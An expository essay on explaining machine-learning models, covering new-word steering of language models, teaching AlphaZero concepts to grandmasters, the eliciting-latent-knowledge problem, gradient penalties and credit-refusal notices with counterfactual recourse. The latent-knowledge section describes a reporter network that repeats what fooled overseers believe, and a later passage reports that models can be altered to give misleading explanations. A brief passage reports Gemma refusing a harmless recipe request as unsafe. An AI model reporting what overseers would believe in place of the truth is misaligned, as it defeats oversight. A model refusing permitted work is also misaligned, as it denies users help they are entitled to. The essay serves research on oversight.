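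Hewitt and colleagues tried this on a Gemma model. When they asked for answers of a given length, up to 1,000 words, the ordinary model never kept to the limits on their test questions. Many more answers kept to them when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another new word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right one, compared with 69 percent for 10 random guesses. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

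Both words convey a human wish to the machine. To convey a concept from the machine to humans, the researchers had Gemma grade its own answers and trained a new word for the ones it graded highly. They then asked for tiramisu recipes, using the new word in place of "good". When asked for an "extremely good" recipe, Gemma wrote in an effusive style. When asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused, claiming that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma's lowest-graded answers often included refusals, so the researchers did learn something about its grades from the word. The average difference was modest, at 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5.

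### Whether control shows understanding

Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request that the model then fulfils. Follow-up work suggests this is a rather weak test of shared meaning.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, a word closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. They then asked the model what the words meant, and tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Longer descriptions, which another model had summarised from the answers to a questionnaire,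 closed 83 percent of the gap. The best single-word synonyms closed 39 percent.

Some synonyms worked although they made no sense to people. One new word stood for single-sentence answers, and the model listed "lack" as one of its synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect carried over to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. A person could use "lack" to shorten both models' answers without understanding why it worked.

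Passing this check doesn't make a description accurate either. The description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, in an overenthusiastic or unhelpful tone. This description closed 127 percent of the gap, more than the word itself did, probably because nonsense also counts as wrong. But someone reading it would expect gibberish from a word that researchers had trained on incorrect answers.

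It is also unclear how often new words add anything to existing ones. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a new word for brief answers and another for answers suited to children. The word for brevity cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, but a plain English instruction cut it to 55. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, scoring 6.9 out of 10 against 6.1. When asked to explain this second word, the model sometimes invented others, such as "poornessily". People can already express both concepts, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that they can't.

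A new word can also control a model's answers without the model being able to recognize the concept behind it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested whether a model could tell which answers showed a new word's concept, and whether it compared two answers consistently when their order changed. Words trained only through commands like "Give me a w answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method. The pilot doesn't report how well these words controlled the model's answers, but Hewitt and colleagues achieved strong control with commands of the same kind.

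Words trained with questions about the concept had nearly the opposite problem. Africa and Holmes trained one for reckless advice about extreme sports, and three larger models recognised such advice almost perfectly. But the word had little effect when used alone as the system prompt. An English instruction to give dangerous advice made a reckless answer at least 50 times more likely relative to a safe one. The new word made it about two to five times more likely on one model, Qwen, and no more likely on Gemma. Qwen's descriptions of the word included "risky" and "careless", while Gemma's most common description was "understand".

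Control alone doesn't establish what w stands for. Suppose we train w on application letters that the lender's language model approves, all of which mention both a steady job and a high income. When we ask for "a w letter", the model writes more letters that mention both, and the lender approves them all. The control is perfect, but we can't tell whether w stands for the job, the income or both. Asking for "a w letter from somebody without a job" would be more informative. If the new letter mentions a high income and the lender approves it, w probably doesn't depend on the job.

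This test requires words to keep their meaning when combined, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, report that words trained separately for different skills worked together without further training. But when Park and colleagues used their two words in one request, the child-friendliness score dropped from 6.1 to 4.1, not far above the ordinary model's 3.0.

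### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Testing whether people can apply a machine's concept themselves is a more direct way to find out whether they have understood it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in 2023 with concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the line of play it chose from weaker lines it had considered. Many such directions would be useless to people, so the researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it could learn it from example positions, and if patterns from human games didn't already account for it. The concepts had no names. Each consisted of a direction in the activations and a set of positions that illustrated it.

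The pupils were four grandmasters who, as Hewitt and colleagues note, had each won a world championship in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

This is encouraging because the final positions were new, so remembering AlphaZero's earlier moves wouldn't have been enough. But with only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice with this sort of puzzle. The players may also have learned a general lesson, such as taking odd-looking moves more seriously. Testing players on altered positions would help separate these explanations. If a small change to the board removed the reason for AlphaZero's move, a player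 who had grasped the concept should stop choosing that move, while one who had only learned to prefer surprising moves might not.

### Questions that people can't check

In the chess study, the researchers could check each player's choice against AlphaZero's. But people often ask a machine because nobody knows the answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the resulting difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

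In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, receives the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and puts it into words.
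- A simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and says that.

The translator and the simulator both output "yes" when the diamond is there and visible, and "no" when a thief has left an empty pedestal in full view. They disagree only when a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The translator then outputs "no" and the simulator "yes". The people who supply the training answers would also answer "yes" in such cases, so training can't favour the translator, and would penalise it if they included such a case by mistake.

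Staging a few thefts with fake pictures may not solve the problem, because the people who staged them would know the truth. A reporter that predicts what those people believe would also get these cases right, but it could still be wrong about a real theft that fooled everyone.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many other remedies, and for each they looked for a way in which training could still produce a simulator.

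| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give people AI assistants | People can then check harder questions | The reporter learns to predict what people with assistants would believe |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A model of human reasoning is complicated | If the machine's concepts are very unlike ours, translation may be more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person takes time | Translating the state of a huge network may take longer |
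| Penalise use of the predicted video | A simulator has to know what people will see | It can work this out from other parts of the state |
| Demand consistent answers | False answers may contradict one another | The beliefs of a person who has been fooled can be consistent |

These failures are hypothetical. The three researchers wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a remedy once they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. A remedy from the table might well work on a particular network.

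In practice, though, consistency has proved to be a weak test. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as truth would, and found directions that correlated with truth. Farquhar and colleagues later pointed out that many other features meet the same requirement. One example is "what a typical person would say", if the typical person accepts exactly one of the two statements.

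The verbalizers described earlier face a similar problem, because they start from summaries of what a reader would guess, which is closer to the simulator than to the translator. In principle, an experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of reporter by removing the diamond from the predictor's state, leaving the predicted video alone, and seeing whether the reporter's answer changed. But this requires knowing which part of the state represents the diamond, and finding that part was the reason for training a reporter.

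### Telling a model which reasons are right

When people do have a word for the right cause, they may want the machine to use it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a method in 2017 in which people mark the inputs that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph. Training then penalises the model if its output is sensitive to the marked inputs:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )²

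A_nd is 1 if people marked input d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how quickly the sum of log p_nk over the possible labels k changes with input d, where p_nk is the predicted probability of label k in case n. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

One test used handwritten digits with a grey patch in the corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Ordinary training produced a network that relied on the patch and did badly on the test. Marking the patch as irrelevant during training recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is evidence that the penalty changed the causes inside the model and not just its attributions, because randomizing the shade amounts to intervening on the patch.

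The penalty doesn't guarantee such a change, because it applies only to gradients. Suppose the lender's staff mark the job field as irrelevant, and the model computes the probability of approval as

p(j) = 0.05 + 0.9 · (3j² − 2j³)

where j is 1 for applicants with a steady job and 0 for the others. The slope is 5.4 · j · (1 − j), which is 0 at both j = 0 and j = 1. No real form has any other value, so the penalty is zero for every applicant. Yet the model approves 95 percent of applicants with a steady job and 5 percent of those without, and uses nothing else. A gradient attribution would give the job no credit, while changing the job field on a form would reveal its influence immediately.

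Training would rarely produce this exact curve by accident, but developers can produce the same effect on purpose. In 2020, Anders and colleagues showed that they could alter a model to give almost any gradient explanation while barely changing its decisions on real data. Imitating human reasons has a similar weakness. The review classifier that based its decision on "Iran" but highlighted "disappointed" had learned only which words people consider good reasons.

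A safer approach is to train on the what-if claims themselves. The lender's staff could add copies of old forms to the training data, changing the job field but not the decision. A model can fit both versions only if its decision doesn't depend on the job. Similarly, Kaushik and colleagues had people change film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews often failed on the edited ones, but training on both versions largely solved this.

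Such edits cover only what people think of changing, and they are harder to make when a concept isn't a field on a form. Developers can instead use interchange intervention training, but this requires a state that represents only that concept. If the engineers with the circles and squares trained their network to ignore its "colour" variable, the network would also lose information about shape.

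## Reasons given to people refused credit

A lender's staff can run edited application forms through their model to see what its decisions depend on. Refused applicants usually get only a letter, and its contents depend largely on what the law requires the lender to tell them.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses credit, closes an account or makes its terms worse, or declines to raise a credit limit. It must then give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe what the official interpretation of Regulation B adds:

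- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- No particular method of selecting the reasons is compulsory. One example in the interpretation picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants.

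The accuracy rule concerns causes inside the model. A lender that decides on income alone can't give "no steady job" as its reason, even if the applicant's income fell because they lost a job. But because the lender needn't describe how a factor counted, a notice can have very little causal content. An applicant who reads "Number of recent credit inquiries" learns that their inquiries mattered, but not how many would have been acceptable.

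According to Shanklin and colleagues, requiring lenders to state their reasons is meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in 2022 that the duty to give reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025. In April 2026 it also removed the effects test, under which a practice could be illegal because of its discriminatory effects, whatever the lender intended. Shanklin and colleagues say neither step changed the duty to give accurate reasons.

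The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

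The Court of Justice ruled that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation has more causal content than a US notice needs, but it still concerns changes to the model's data, not changes in the person's life.

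CK also had no means of checking what the firm told her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm's formula and scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead ruled that a firm must give information it considers a trade secret to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such rulings also bind other national courts that face a similar question.

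Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR ruling will probably still matter for fully automated refusals.

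### From a score to two reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to select the reasons for a US notice. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. Their example, which uses simulated customers, runs as follows:

1. Score the application. A neural network gives the applicant a 29.4 percent probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 25 percent.
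2. Choose an approved profile for comparison. The example uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each input, with a default probability of 1.6 percent.
3. Convert both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This gives −0.876 for the applicant and −4.117 for the profile, a difference of 3.241.
4. Combine the ten inputs into five factors, because several inputs measure nearly the same thing.
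5. Divide the difference among the factors with Baseline Shapley, a version of Shapley values that fills in missing features from the approved profile.
6. List the factors with the largest shares.

| Factor | Share of the difference in log-odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Utilization (how much of the available credit is in use) | 0.018 | 0.5% |
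| Past-due accounts | 0 | 0% |

The notice would therefore give two reasons, the length of the applicant's credit history and the number of inquiries.

These reasons explain why the applicant falls short of a very good profile, not why they missed the cut-off. A default probability of 25 percent corresponds to log-odds of −1.099, so the applicant missed approval by only 0.223. The procedure divides up a difference more than fourteen times as large. If the shares simply added up, removing the inquiries alone would lower the default probability to about 11 percent, and the bank would approve the application. The applicant's three inquiries from the past twelve months will drop out of the count if they stop applying for credit, whereas a credit history lengthens only with time. The second reason on the notice is therefore probably the more useful one, but nothing in the notice indicates this.

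Combining inputs also hides detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of fields doesn't determine which field the notice should name. If a lender groups everything about revolving credit, the problem could be high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and each calls for a different response. The shares can also add up to the whole difference even if the lender chose the wrong profile for comparison.

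### Three measures that disagree

An auditor needs a measure to check whether such reasons are faithful. Shanklin and colleagues compare three from the literature. The symbol s stands for the model's score in favour of the decision (here, refusal), x for the application, φ for a feature attribution and R for the set of features that the explanation names.

- Infidelity is E[ ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]. The auditor makes random changes I to the input and compares the drop in score that the attribution predicts with the actual drop. Lower is better.
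- Sufficiency is s(x) − s(x with only R). The auditor keeps only the named features and measures how much of the score disappears. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(x without R). The auditor removes the named features and measures how far the score falls. Higher is better.

Suppose a lender gives a penalty of 6 for a past default and 8 for high debts combined with a short credit history, and counts only the larger penalty. An applicant with all three problems gets 8. Explanation A assigns 6 to the default and 1 each to the debts and the history, so it names the default as the main reason. Explanation B assigns 0 to the default, 3 to the debts and 2 to the history, so it names the debts.

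Removing the default leaves the penalty at 8, while removing either of the other problems lowers it to 6, so the actual drops are 0, 2 and 2. To measure infidelity, the auditor removes one problem at a time, each equally often.

| Measure | Explanation A (default) | Explanation B (debts) | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | (6² + 1² + 1²)/3 ≈ 12.7 | (0² + 1² + 0²)/3 ≈ 0.3 | B |
| Sufficiency | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 0 = 8 | A |
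| Comprehensiveness | 8 − 8 = 0 | 8 − 6 = 2 | B |

A scores higher on sufficiency because the default alone would have produced a penalty of 6, whereas high debts without a short history produce none. B scores higher on comprehensiveness because clearing the debts would lower this applicant's penalty and clearing the default wouldn't. Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four features to prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

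They conclude that the measures share a requirement that an explanation make an accurate claim about the model. But a bare list of reasons doesn't specify which claim it makes. "Because of your default" could mean that the default was enough to cause the penalty, or that there would have been no penalty without it. In this case one reading is roughly right and the other is wrong, so the auditor has to know what the explanation is for before choosing a measure.

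### What the purpose of a notice can settle

Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to the bank's procedure. They show that listing the k largest shares amounts to choosing the notice N with the highest value of

Corr( s(x) − s(x without D), |N ∩ D| / k )

Here D is a randomly chosen group of factors whose values the auditor replaces with those of the approved profile. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when D contains more of the factors listed in the notice. At least two choices in the formula need justification, namely which profile to use and how to treat factors with a joint effect.

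A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant to qualify. Both are good reasons to choose a profile close to the cut-off, and the official example that uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score also supports this choice. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, although the published example uses a much better one.

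Joint effects are harder to divide into separate reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, while past-due accounts add 3 and inquiries add 2.5 independently. The bank's procedure assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice with two reasons would name past-due accounts and inquiries. But lowering utilization alone would remove the full 4. If the applicant's file overstated utilization, the notice would give them no reason to check that figure.

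Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting one, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat joint effects. Their analysis shows the bank's choice, but the bank would still have to justify it. Since applicants want to know what would lead to approval, one option is to test that directly.

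### Correct reasons that lead to another refusal

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) runs this test on explanations written by language models. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies the family. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

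Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, with the request unchanged. When several sets of facts are each enough for a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every set. For the lender with the penalties of 6 and 8, suppose any penalty of 5 or more means refusal. The default alone is enough for refusal, and so are the high debts and short history together. A useful letter must therefore name the default and one of the other two problems. Explanations A and B each name only one problem as the main reason, so an applicant who fixed only that problem would be refused again, whichever measure the auditor had used.

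In six of seven rule systems, taken from US benefit programmes and software access controls, citing a single reason would not have been enough for at least 95 percent of refusals that had several separate reasons. Arunkumar V also collected explanations of refusals from 20 language models. When a refusal had several reasons, checking that a cited reason was correct was no better than chance at identifying the explanations that would work. Of the explanations that fully covered at least one reason, 37 percent left the person without a way to approval. The strongest models, however, gave workable explanations in 92 to 99 percent of cases.

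These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they aren't rates for real applicants. The rules also differ from many credit scores, where a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. The test is lenient because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't include that change. In the three benefit systems, no explanation could help with between 45 and 86 percent of refusals with several reasons, because changing only things that people could reasonably be told to change wouldn't reverse them.

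### Advice on a form and advice in life

A lender could tell applicants which change would have led to approval. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. An example is "with an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan". The lender searches for the smallest change to the form that reverses the decision:

min d(x, x′) such that f(x′) = approve

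Here x is the applicant's form, x′ is the changed one, d measures the distance between them, and f is the model. The lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works, and the result is the kind of information the EU Court later suggested could be enough.

The same three researchers make a related argument in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019). Most explanation methods produce a simplified copy of the model that is reliable near one case and can mislead elsewhere. People affected by a decision may instead want to know what they could do differently next time. A counterfactual explanation describes an application form with different entries but doesn't tell applicants how to bring about those changes, so it answers their question less fully than it seems to.

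In 2021, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera objected that good advice needs a model of causes in the world. Suppose a lender adds income and savings, both in tens of thousands, and approves applicants with a total of at least 10. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 3 has a total of 7. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest form that passes has an income of 5.5 and savings of 4.5, so the applicant seems to need to raise each by 1.5.

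But people who earn more often save more. Suppose that for this applicant

savings = 0.5 · income + u

where u stands for everything else that affects their savings. The present figures give u = 3 − 0.5 · 4 = 1. If the applicant raises their income to 6, their savings rise to 0.5 · 6 + 1 = 4, and the total is 10. They need only one improvement of 2, because the rest follows from it.

| | Income | Savings | Total | Distance from the present form | What the applicant has to do |
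|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present form | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | |
| Nearest form that passes | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 2.12 | Apparently, raise both by 1.5 |
| Result of raising income | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2.24 | Raise income by 2 |

On paper, the second route is slightly longer. In life it may well be easier, because the applicant doesn't have to find the extra savings separately. Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest action instead of the nearest form:

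min cost(a) such that f(x after do(a)) = approve

Ignoring causes can also make advice too optimistic. Suppose the lender advises an applicant to raise their income to 7, which would be enough if their savings stayed at 3. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city, their savings might fall by half the increase in income, to 1.5. The total would then be 8.5, and the lender would refuse them again. It would still be true that the model would pass a form with an income of 7 and savings of 3, as the lender claimed.

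As with jobs and incomes, the lender can't tell from its records how income affects savings, and the effect may differ from person to person. A lender without this knowledge could still describe the changed form accurately, as long as it doesn't present the form as a plan. It could also leave out changes that nobody can make. Nair and colleagues mention searching only among the inputs an applicant can readily change.

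### When the model changes before the applicant returns

Raising income or building savings may take months, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 6 and savings of 4, but the new model multiplies income by 0.9 before adding savings. The total is now 0.9 · 6 + 4 = 9.4, so the applicant is refused again, although the old model would have approved them.

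The smallest change is especially fragile because it takes the applicant only just past the cut-off. Nair and colleagues warn that the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate from data. In 2020, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju found that advice that is easier to follow is more likely to stop working when the data or model changes. In 2021, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed searching for advice that would still work under a range of possible new models.

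More durable advice usually requires a larger change from the applicant. If this applicant aimed for a total of 11 under the old model, they would need to raise their income by about 2.67 instead of 2. With an income of 6.67 and savings of 4.33, they would score about 10.3 under the new model and pass. But the margin protects only against model changes of roughly the size the lender expected. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would shift the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender.

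Research on retraining mostly uses public datasets, and a lender's updates may be larger or smaller than the changes tested. The evidence about the notices is also limited. Nair and colleagues used simulated customers, and a patent application doesn't establish that the bank sends notices produced this way. Nair and colleagues also note that real credit decisions are often more complex and may involve a person. The reasons for the model's score could then differ from the reasons for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues set human involvement aside and analysed the procedure rather than letters that applicants had received.

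To find out whether notices work, researchers would need to follow refused applicants over time and compare the reasons in each letter with what the person then changed and with the lender's next decision. Nair and colleagues, Shanklin and colleagues, and Arunkumar V did not do this. Lenders already have some of the necessary records, including the letters and any later applications to the same lender. Those records would still miss people who gave up after the first refusal, including some who might have qualified with better advice.
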